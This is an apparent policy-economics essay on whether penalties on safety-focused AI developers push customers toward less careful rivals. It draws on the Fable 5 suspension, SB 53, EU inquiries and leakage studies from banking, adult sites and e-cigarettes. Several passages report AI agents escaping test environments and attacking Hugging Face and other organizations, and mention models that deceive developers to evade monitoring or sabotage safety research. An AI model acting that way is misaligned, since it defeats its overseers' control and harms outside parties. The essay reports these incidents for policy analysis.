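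Ramp's broader data show no loss of customers. In June, the share of American firms paying Anthropic rose 1.4 points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's fell 0.1 points to 39.5%. Anthropic gained another 1.1 points in July. Because Ramp counts paying firms, these figures rule out mass cancellations but not a shift in usage.

At the time, much of the talk of a Chinese victory rested on share prices and publicity. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order. Z.ai alluded to the suspension when promoting GLM-5.2, saying that rules should not be able to take frontier AI away. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and these investors were reacting to a new model as well as to the order. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst quoted in *Quantitative Analysis*, expected "partial routing,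 not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some of their work to GLM-5.2 and keep their other models.

### Why the test is weak

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have tested it thoroughly or built a product around it. Those who had begun using it could go back to a model they knew. Suspending Opus 4.8 instead would have disrupted far more work, because it had been in use longer.

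The suspension was also too short for many businesses to choose and approve a new supplier. Customers had good reason to wait, because within a week of the order an Anthropic executive in Seoul told reporters that the company was "very confident" the models would return in the coming days. They would not have had that reason under a permanent ban.

During the suspension, OpenAI, the rival most likely to gain, could offer most customers only GPT-5.5 and not its best model, GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was unreleased for the first two weeks, and only a small approved group could use it in the last few days. If it had been widely available on 12 June, more customers might have left Anthropic.

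These limits mostly make the experiment understate the effect of a longer or broader order. This order removed one model, and Anthropic kept most of its business. When a penalty covers a single product, the developer's other products are the nearest substitutes. If the order had covered every Claude model, customers would have had to leave Anthropic or go without.

Researchers could run a better test with OpenRouter's request logs. They could follow the accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June and compare the models those accounts used afterward with the models used by similar accounts that had not tried it. This would separate users who lost Fable 5 from users who just became interested in GLM-5.2 when it came out.

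Investors faced risks beyond the immediate loss of customers. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its central forecast of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion after the order. But the low end of its 80% range for the company's value 90 days after going public fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion when the order ended. These figures are one forecaster's judgments, not market data.

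### Slow uptake after the return

Businesses bought surprisingly little of Fable 5 once it was available to them. Ramp compared July use of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable new model, at companies that use Ramp's tool for managing token spending. The list prices come from Ramp, Gordon and Info-Tech Research Group.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $10 | $5 |
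| Price per million output tokens | $50 | $30 |
| Share of the developer's tokens | 6% | 25% |
| Share of spending on the developer's models | 11.4% | 23% |

Ramp attributes this to price. Its figures imply that companies paid about twice as much per token for Fable 5 as for Anthropic's other models, but slightly less per token for Sol than the average for OpenAI's other models. A company therefore had to decide that Fable 5 was worth a large premium over a Claude model that already did the job. Willison published a separate breakdown of Ramp's July data, in which Opus 4.8 brought in three and a half times as much money as Fable 5. Buyers elsewhere were also reluctant to pay for the best models. According to Tunguz, 84% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models below the state of the art, and the six that accounted for most of those tokens cost 2.5% as much as Fable 5.

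Anthropic's policy of keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days may also have put some of them off. Anthropic keeps the data to investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted that this "carries real costs for us with customers". A hospital or bank with strict rules on confidential data might be unable to accept the policy. Programmers could use Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5 through GitHub Copilot with no data retention. The 30-day rule dates from Fable 5's launch, so the order did not cause it. Nobody has published uptake by industry, which would show whether companies with the most sensitive data were the most reluctant.

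The order has a clearer connection to complaints about blocked requests. Gizmodo reports that users were calling the safeguards oversensitive within hours of the launch, and the classifier that Anthropic added to end the dispute made them stricter. Because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, some people who chose Fable 5 got the older model instead, which may have lowered Fable 5's measured share. Those users stayed with Anthropic, but a programmer who keeps getting a weaker model than they asked for may eventually try a competitor's.

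Lost trust is harder to measure. *Quantitative Analysis* found that on the programmers' forum Hacker News, anger at the government faded during June while criticism of Anthropic grew, especially over the limits on subscribers' use of Fable 5 after its return. But forum users are a small, vocal group, and Anthropic was gaining business customers at the same time. Companies that trusted Anthropic may still have hesitated to depend on a model that the government had shut down once. That fear should have faded, and use of Fable 5 should have risen, as the weeks passed without another order. But *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reported in late August that Fable 5 had leveled off at about 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools. A lasting price difference fits that pattern better, although Anthropic's release of Opus 5 on 24 July could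 also have held Fable 5 back.

Fable 5 also lost most of its head start because of the suspension. Without the order, it would have been on sale for at least three weeks before the wider release of GPT-5.6, long enough for some companies to test and commit to it. Instead, it returned shortly before GPT-5.6, which was cheaper, became widely available. OpenAI's annualized revenue then rose 35% in less than two months to more than $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures that Willison cites. Some of the buyers behind that growth might have chosen Fable 5 if it had stayed on sale, and data on customers who left would not include them.

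### Whether foreign buyers drew a lasting lesson

Foreign customers had the strongest reason to leave, because the order named them. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of Parliament, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau urged Europeans to support local companies such as Mistral. A European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. In South Korea, the founder of the AI company Upstage called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible.

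Lifting the order did not fully restore equal treatment. The exemption of 26 June covered US organizations, and when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for partners abroad. A foreign bank or telecommunications company that had used Mythos to find flaws in its systems therefore learned that American competitors could get it back first. That gives the company a reason to keep a second supplier even if it trusts Anthropic, because Anthropic did not control the decision.

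These customers would not all move to equally careful developers. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, whose safety ratings are close to Anthropic's, for help with cybersecurity. A European company that took Bardella's advice and chose Mistral would move to the lowest-scoring developer in the Future of Life Institute's index, and Z.ai scored only slightly higher. OpenAI is also subject to the US government, so the developer that best protects a buyer from another export order may be one of the least careful.

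It is unclear whether many buyers acted on these concerns. Politicians' statements don't show what anyone bought, and Ramp's data cover American businesses. Usage on OpenRouter can't settle the question either, because Chinese models had been growing rapidly there since well before the order. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) shows their share of usage rising from about 2% in mid-2025 to more than half. Governments had also started national AI programs before June 2026, though the order strengthened the case for them. A better measure would be whether foreign organizations that lost access renewed their contracts with Anthropic, and whether they added a supplier outside the United States when they did. Such decisions can take years, as they did after the United States tightened export controls on satellites.

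## Penalties for promising and disclosing more

Both US actions named Anthropic, but a rule that applies to every developer can also penalize careful ones more if regulators act on what companies promise or admit. A developer that publishes detailed commitments gives regulators more to enforce, and one that reports its own accidents gives them more to investigate. Few customers are likely to leave over a missed safety test. The bigger danger is that developers will promise and disclose less to protect themselves. In the accounting identity, that could raise harm per unit of use even if no customers switched developers.

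### Enforcing a developer's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, shows the problem most clearly. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers, but the law doesn't say where to set the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, so the fines enforce whatever the company chose to promise.

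A company that promises less risks less in fines. Suppose a careful developer promises 40 safety checks a year and misses 5% of them, while a careless one promises 10 and misses 10%. The careful developer completes 38 checks and the careless one 9, but the careful developer faces up to twice the fines because it has committed two violations instead of one. Vague wording also lowers the risk, since a promise to "consider" something is hard to violate.

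The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned wording of this kind. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against models that deceive their developers or sabotage safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. California's attorney general, who alone can sue under the law, would not say whether he was investigating.

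Whoever is right, OpenAI would have had nothing to violate if it had never promised the safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little: a company picks its own safety plan, describes it honestly and can change it as needed. A developer that weakens its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can avoid a violation by dropping a promise before breaking it.

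A company can also limit the risk by keeping its legal commitments separate from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This lets a company keep making ambitious promises in the voluntary document while the state enforces the compliance framework. The law still bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either document.

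The fines are too small to affect market share directly. In the first half of 2026, $1 million was about 16 minutes of revenue for Anthropic. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises could cost it much more, especially if it sells itself on safety. Publication also puts some pressure on companies to promise more, because customers and journalists can see which companies promise very little in their frameworks.

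A minimum standard for all large developers would reduce the advantage of promising less. If the law in the invented example required 30 checks from everyone and fined companies only for missing those, the careless developer, still missing 10%, would average three violations, while the careful developer would average 1.5. The careful developer would not be fined for missing any of its ten additional checks.

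California deliberately didn't set such a standard. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, defends letting companies design their own precautions while the government checks their claims, because AI changes so fast that rules written too early could lock in ineffective methods. According to the report, California still has to decide how much detail frameworks must include. Requiring more detail would make it harder for companies to hide behind vague wording. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

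OpenAI has since asked for something closer to a minimum standard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. But in August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, it urged California to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI was already paying for such measures, so the requirement would have raised costs more for less careful rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the requirement could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which can less easily afford extra staff and monitoring.

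Exempting small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold, addresses Kimura's objection but leaves careless small developers outside the standard. Business could then move to those developers, much as lending has moved from banks to less regulated lenders.

### Who signed the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on all developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with additional safety duties for the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The table shows which companies had signed the code by August 2025, when the duties took effect, and their grades in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index.

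| Developer | Parts of the code signed | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | C+ |
| OpenAI | All | C |
| Google | All | C |
| Meta | None | D+ |
| Alibaba | None | D- |
| Z.ai | None | D- |
| xAI | Safety and security only | F |
| DeepSeek | None | F |
| Mistral | All | F |

The three highest-rated developers signed in full, but so did Mistral, the lowest-rated. Signing shows that a company accepts the commitments, but it is little evidence of how well the company will carry them out. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

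A company that refuses to sign must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties, and the Commission has warned that such companies may face more requests for information. The Commission says it will focus on whether companies that sign follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets fines. This design is better than SB 53's in one respect, because companies benefit from making specific promises. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so refusing had few consequences in the first year. The consequences now depend on whether the Commission examines the companies that didn't sign.

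Signing the code should make little difference to incident reporting, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they signed. If regulators enforce that duty equally, a company can't hide its incidents by refusing to sign. But they will have trouble enforcing it against a company that neither signs nor publishes much, since they may not learn that an incident happened.

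### Inquiries that begin with a company's own reports

The first test of the Commission's new powers involves two companies that signed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had broken into Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says that the Commission's AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and then asked them for more information.

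The Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales. At Anthropic's July 2026 revenue rate, that would be nearly $2 billion, far more than California's $1 million. The case may fail because the Act exempts research, and lawyers quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) dispute that the Act covers these incidents.

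If the investigations drove customers away, the result could be worse than if only one company had been penalized. In the invented market from earlier, if A and B, the two most careful developers, each lose 5 points of usage to C and D in proportion to the latter's shares, total harm rises by 23 units. That is about twice the increase when A alone lost 10 points and B gained more than half of them. There is no evidence yet that any customers have left over the EU inquiry, which concerns internal testing and doesn't restrict any product.

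It's also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic are in trouble because they were open. OpenAI maintains that every major lab has found similar problems. If so, other companies have escaped attention by saying less. But OpenAI and Anthropic also build some of the most capable agents, so they may have had more incidents. And according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, so it could not have kept the attack secret for long.

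That complaint, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of breaking California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It followed a formal investigation and a subpoena, which the California Attorney General's Office announced while saying it was also monitoring the rest of the industry (2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit seemed to single out the company over an industry-wide problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the suit drove customers to Anthropic, they would move to the one developer with a higher safety score than OpenAI's, the reverse of the shift the claim predicts.

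The suit seeks to punish OpenAI partly for disclosing too little. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The state also argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them its experiments were under strict control. A company reading the complaint could conclude that it should publish everything, or that it should publish nothing, make no assurances and keep few records for an investigator to find.

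Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But the specific incidents in the complaint's opening paragraph all involve OpenAI or Anthropic. If the evidence is about those two companies, suing all five doesn't spread the burden evenly.

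### Making it cheaper to report

A company deciding whether to report an accident can compare two costs. Let R be what reporting will cost it, P the penalty if it hides the accident and someone finds out, and d the chance that someone does. Reporting is cheaper when

> R < d × P

Suppose the penalty for a concealed accident is $100 million and the chance of discovery is 25%. Hiding the accident then has an expected cost of $25 million, so a company that cares only about money will report it only if reporting costs less than that. When the victim already knows, as Hugging Face did, the chance of discovery is close to 100%, and a small discount on the penalty is enough to make reporting worthwhile. The discount has to be much larger for accidents that never leave a company's own systems, which are the ones regulators would otherwise miss.

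SB 53 offers no reduced fine for self-reporting, but it does limit public disclosure of the reports. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state exempts these reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. Complying with the rule therefore doesn't automatically create bad publicity that could benefit a developer's competitors.

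However, the duty to report is narrow. Developers must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The test-environment escapes of summer 2026 hurt nobody physically, so many of them may not have qualified. A broader definition would require reports from companies that can now stay quiet about such accidents without consequences.

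Leniency also has to be limited. If reporting an accident canceled the whole penalty, a developer could run reckless tests and avoid punishment by reporting the results. One solution is to keep developers fully liable for harm to others, and to reduce or waive the part of a fine that punishes poor precautions only if they report the accident promptly and fix the problem.

Regulators can also raise d by finding problems themselves. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a system in which AI companies must hire government-licensed private inspectors. Inspectors choose whether to pay for good detection methods, and the companies see that choice before deciding how safe to be. In the most important case, companies behave safely only when detection is good.

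Bova and colleagues recommend paying inspectors even when they find nothing, but withholding the fee if the government discovers that they missed unsafe behavior they should have caught. Paying inspectors for each unsafe company they catch would give them no reason to invest in being good, because a good inspector frightens companies into behaving safely and so earns nothing. The recommended scheme requires a government capable of checking the inspectors, and it can slow companies down unnecessarily when the real risk is low. Its advantage here is that inspectors examine a secretive developer as closely as an open one.

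### Rules that cover only one part of the supply chain

Many AI products pass through two companies. One builds a general-purpose model, and another, the specialist, turns it into something like software for hospitals. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled what happens when the law sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. The simplest version has four moves:

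1. The regulator announces the minimum levels.
2. The developer and the specialist agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level s₀, at a cost of s₀².
4. The specialist raises safety to a final level s₁, at a cost of (s₁ − s₀)².

Safer products earn more in this model, and here total revenue equals s₁. Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. If they split revenue equally, their profits are

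> Developer: ½s₁ − s₀²
>
> Specialist: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding any more would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. The developer faces the same trade-off and also supplies 0.25, so the final level is 0.5.

Suppose the law requires the specialist alone to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 the companies had reached voluntarily. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the specialist has to supply all 0.49 itself. That costs it 0.240 of its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer keeps its whole 0.245 share, whereas it would have earned only 0.188 by investing in safety. It therefore stops investing, and the final safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

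Without the rule, this strategy would have failed, because if the developer had supplied nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the developer's revenue would have fallen by half. The rule makes the specialist make up the shortfall. The table applies the model's formulas to several minimum levels, again with an equal split.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
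|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter, which is more than a minimum of 0.49 does. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires however the revenue is split, as long as each company gets a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, but if it applies only to the specialist, it can leave that company with no profit while the developer does very well.

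Setting minimums for both companies removes the developer's option of spending nothing. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each would have liked the other to spend more on safety, but neither could trust the other to keep an agreement to do so when its turn came, and the law makes that agreement enforceable.

The model supports part of the claim about penalties, since a rule on one company can make another less careful. This doesn't happen through lost business, because the developer and specialist are partners and customers have no rival developers to switch to. The model also assumes that nobody can break the law without being caught. The result depends on customers paying more for safer products. If customers don't care about safety, neither company invests in it voluntarily, so a weak rule has no voluntary investment to reduce.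 The model is most relevant to laws that regulate uses of AI, such as medical or hiring software, but not the underlying AI models.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Whether developers become less careful under pressure is harder to establish, but several have written the possibility into their policies. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

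Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has no comparable exception, but it describes some of its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that they may protect society only if every relevant organization adopts them.

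OpenAI can use its exception only after a rival has released something, whereas Anthropic could have used its old one based on a rival's expected progress. But OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits how far it can lower its standards, and Anthropic's old clause had no such limit. In both cases, the company itself decides whether the conditions have been met.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision went further by changing the default. The old policy set a general duty to stop, which a competitor's behavior could excuse. Under the new one, Purnell reports in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, Anthropic won't delay potentially dangerous development if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A penalty that took away enough revenue or computing power to erase Anthropic's lead would therefore also release the company from its promise to delay.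 Neither OpenAI's exception nor Anthropic's policy makes lost revenue by itself a reason to lower safeguards, so a penalty that did not change the developers' relative positions would not trigger either one.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic said it made the change because policy had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth" and discussion of safety had made little progress in the federal government. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

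Landymore, in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*, calls this a "spurious justification". He grants that the argument about weak competitors may be partly true, but objects that Anthropic had stopped even pretending to lead by example. He also argues that political conditions can change, and that the case for such commitments grows stronger as AI becomes more dangerous. As his criticism shows, Anthropic's argument leaves out the influence that a promise to pause can have on rivals and lawmakers, even if the company never has to carry it out. The promise loses that influence when the company withdraws it as soon as it becomes difficult to keep.

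Landymore also points out that Anthropic published the new policy on the day Hegseth gave it his ultimatum. But the promise to pause training, which the policy dropped, had little to do with the two prohibitions that the Pentagon wanted removed, and Anthropic kept those despite the government's threats. Keeping the promise would have made Anthropic lose ground to competitors. This suggests that competition was the main pressure, although wanting to look less obstructive in Washington could have played some part.

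OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence in the other direction. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, until it could strengthen security, and said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This account comes from OpenAI, which wanted to repair its reputation, but the company accepted a delay despite intense competitive pressure. OpenAI may have acted differently from Anthropic because it was responding to an accident that had already happened, whereas Anthropic's promise concerned a future danger.

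Two cases are too few to show how developers usually respond. Researchers could compare the dates on which companies weakened their safety commitments with the dates of rivals' releases, large losses of business and government actions. If commitments mostly weaken after a rival pulls ahead, penalties matter mainly through their effect on the race. If commitments weaken after a loss of revenue even when the company's position in the race is unchanged, penalties are more dangerous than the written clauses suggest. Experiments in which people fall behind in a simulated race can separate these causes more clearly, though the participants have much less at stake than developers do.

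## Uneven regulation in other industries

Governments have long regulated some firms more tightly than their competitors, and economists have measured how customers responded. They use the term *leakage* for the part of a regulated activity that moves to firms or places the rule doesn't cover. Several of these rules took effect at different times for different firms or regions, which gives researchers the comparison groups that the two actions against Anthropic lack. But most of the studies measure loans, sales or website visits rather than the harm these cause, so they are good evidence about where business goes but weaker evidence about whether the public ends up worse off.

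### Bank lending

A bank's *capital* is roughly the money its owners have put in, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount relative to the bank's assets. A higher minimum makes the bank safer but also makes lending more expensive, because capital usually costs more to raise than debt.

Between 1998 and 2007, the British regulator set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirements applied to 104 banks, including the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to 173 branches of foreign banks, which lent in the same market under their home countries' rules, typically a flat 8%. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used the regulator's confidential records to study what happened when a bank's requirement changed. The regulator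 based its decisions mainly on how well a bank organized and reported on its business, not on how fast its lending was growing, so the economists could treat the changes as close to a natural experiment.

A bank whose minimum rose by a tenth, say from 10% to 11%, cut its lending by about 7%. For each foreign branch, Aiyar and colleagues then constructed a comparison group of regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When higher minimums made the group lend 1% less, the branch lent about 3% more. The average branch lent only £630 million a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, but there were more branches. The overall leakage was therefore

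> 3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

For every £100 that regulated banks stopped lending, the branches lent about £33 more. Borrowers probably replaced more than £33 in total, since some could also have turned to lenders abroad or sold bonds.

The branches took on far more of this business than their size would suggest. By the same figures, they did only about a tenth of all lending, so under the proportional diversion described earlier, most of the lost loans would have gone to other regulated banks. But in preliminary tests, regulated banks did not respond significantly to changes in each other's minimums. Aiyar and colleagues think the branches had the advantage because their requirements were lower. If AI customers behave like these borrowers, the developers with the fewest costly precautions could gain more than they would in proportion to their market shares.

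Nobody measured whether this made the financial system more dangerous. The branches had lower capital requirements than the average British bank, which had to hold about 11%. But the British regulator often required more capital from a bank because it saw particular weaknesses there, so a branch's lower requirement doesn't prove that it made riskier loans.

A second banking case shows more directly why leakage and harm are different. In 2013, American regulators issued guidance to make banks more cautious about *leveraged loans*, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. The guidance did not cover nonbank lenders, such as investment funds. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that it mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators clarified it. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks.

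The second step of the claim about penalties held here, but the third did not. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that the nonbanks had laxer lending policies than the banks. They did find that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for the new loans, so some of the risk that regulators had tried to remove from banks may have returned indirectly.

Two of the regulators withdrew the guidance in December 2025. The OCC (2025), which supervises national banks, complained that the guidance had pushed leveraged lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter". Its other objections included that the guidance was too broad and had not been submitted to Congress as the law required. Still, the regulators responded to leakage by loosening the rule for banks, even though the best evidence did not show that the lenders gaining the business were less careful. A government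 persuaded that penalizing a safety-focused AI developer shifts market share to less careful competitors could make the same mistake.

### Age checks on adult websites

Since January 2023, 25 US states have required pornography websites to verify that their users are adults. The laws apply to all sites with enough adult content. Pornhub, the largest, introduced age checks in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly all of the other 24 states, while its main competitors, XVideos and XNXX, changed nothing.

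Foreign ownership alone doesn't explain why Pornhub complied and XVideos and XNXX did not. XVideos and XNXX belong to a Czech company that American states would struggle to fine, but Pornhub's owner is also foreign, with headquarters in Canada. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) suggests that Pornhub complied because it was the best-known site and wanted to avoid another scandal, having already come under scrutiny for hosting child sexual abuse material. If so, a law whose text treated every company equally did the most harm to the one with the most public attention. A prominent AI developer that promotes itself as safety-focused could be in a similar position.

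Search data seem to show users moving almost one for one from Pornhub to XVideos after states adopted age-verification laws. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of states that hadn't, chosen to match its earlier search trends. Over the three months after the laws took effect, Google searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else, rose by 23.6%. The researchers had registered their method in advance, and their results held up under many other reasonable methods.

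However, these percentages don't give a diversion ratio. Google scores each search term relative to its own peak, so a 48% rise for one site doesn't cancel a 51% fall for another. VPN users may also appear in the data as searchers in another state. The published version of the study, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), concludes that the laws probably reduced total consumption even as users moved.

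Brown and colleagues measured this directly, using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users between 2022 and 2024. They knew each device's home location even when its owner used a VPN. They compared states where Pornhub blocked access, around the week of the block, with states where it was still available. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours people had been spending on the 25 leading adult sites.

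| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Already on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Stayed on complying sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from complying to noncomplying sites | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

The complying sites actually lost only 20 hours. About half of that time went to sites that ignored the law (a diversion ratio of about 50%), and the rest went to neither group. Time spent on the noncomplying sites rose by about a fifth, much less than the increase in searches for XVideos alone might suggest.

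Critics had warned that the laws would push people toward obscure and more dangerous sites. Brown and colleagues tracked more than 200,000 smaller sites and found no meaningful movement to them. Nearly all the diverted time went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already popular and were the two biggest sites ignoring the law. A similar pattern in AI would be reassuring if the most popular alternatives to a penalized developer were careful ones.

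The laws are meant to protect children, but the panel contains only adults. The indirect evidence about children is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 were more likely than those aged 25 to 44 to keep watching through a VPN, which suggests that teenagers might do the same. But desktop time on adult sites fell more in households with children than in those without. The records also leave out private browsing, cover only about two months after each block, and come mostly from desktop computers, although most visits to Pornhub are from phones. The actual split between evading, switching and stopping could therefore be quite different from the one measured.

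### Flavored e-cigarettes

Some rules leave out a competing product on purpose. In January 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would prioritize removing e-cigarette cartridges in flavors other than tobacco and menthol, because teenagers were using those products. It did not prioritize disposable e-cigarettes, which came in the same fruit and candy flavors.

Ali, Seidenberg and colleagues (2023), in *E-cigarette Unit Sales by Product and Flavor Type, and Top-Selling Brands*, followed sales in ordinary shops through the end of 2022. Disposables rose from 24.7% to 51.8% of units sold, while total sales grew by 46.6% and the number of brands increased from 184 to 269. These figures leave it unclear whether the rule backfired as badly as the change in shares suggests, because unit sales of disposables roughly tripled while those of other products fell by only about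 6%.

| Units sold per four weeks | January 2020 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cartridges in targeted flavors | 3.0 million | almost none |
| Tobacco and menthol cartridges | 8.7 million | 10.8 million |
| Disposables | 3.8 million | 11.8 million |

Disposables gained about 8 million units, more than two and a half times the number of targeted cartridges sold in January 2020. So even if every buyer of a targeted cartridge had switched to disposables, most of the growth would need another explanation. The January figure is somewhat low, since sales of mint cartridges had been falling for months. But *E-cigarette Unit Sales, by Product and Flavor Type*, an earlier analysis of sales data, dates the rise in disposables to August 2019, before the government announced a plan to restrict flavors. Disposables would probably have grown without the rule, which removed some of their competition.

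Following individual users gives a better measure of leakage. *Youth Use of e-Cigarette Flavor and Device Combinations and Brands* (Kasza, Hammond and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey that interviewed the same young people in 2019 and 2021. Of those who had used sweet-flavored cartridges in 2019, 51.5% were still using e-cigarettes two years later, compared with 47.6% of those who had used other products. If the rule had made people quit, the share still using e-cigarettes should have been lower among the sweet-cartridge users. Among those who continued, 84% had switched to a product outside the rule. These results suggest that leakage among existing young users of the targeted cartridges was close to complete. However, the sample included only 291 sweet-cartridge users, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

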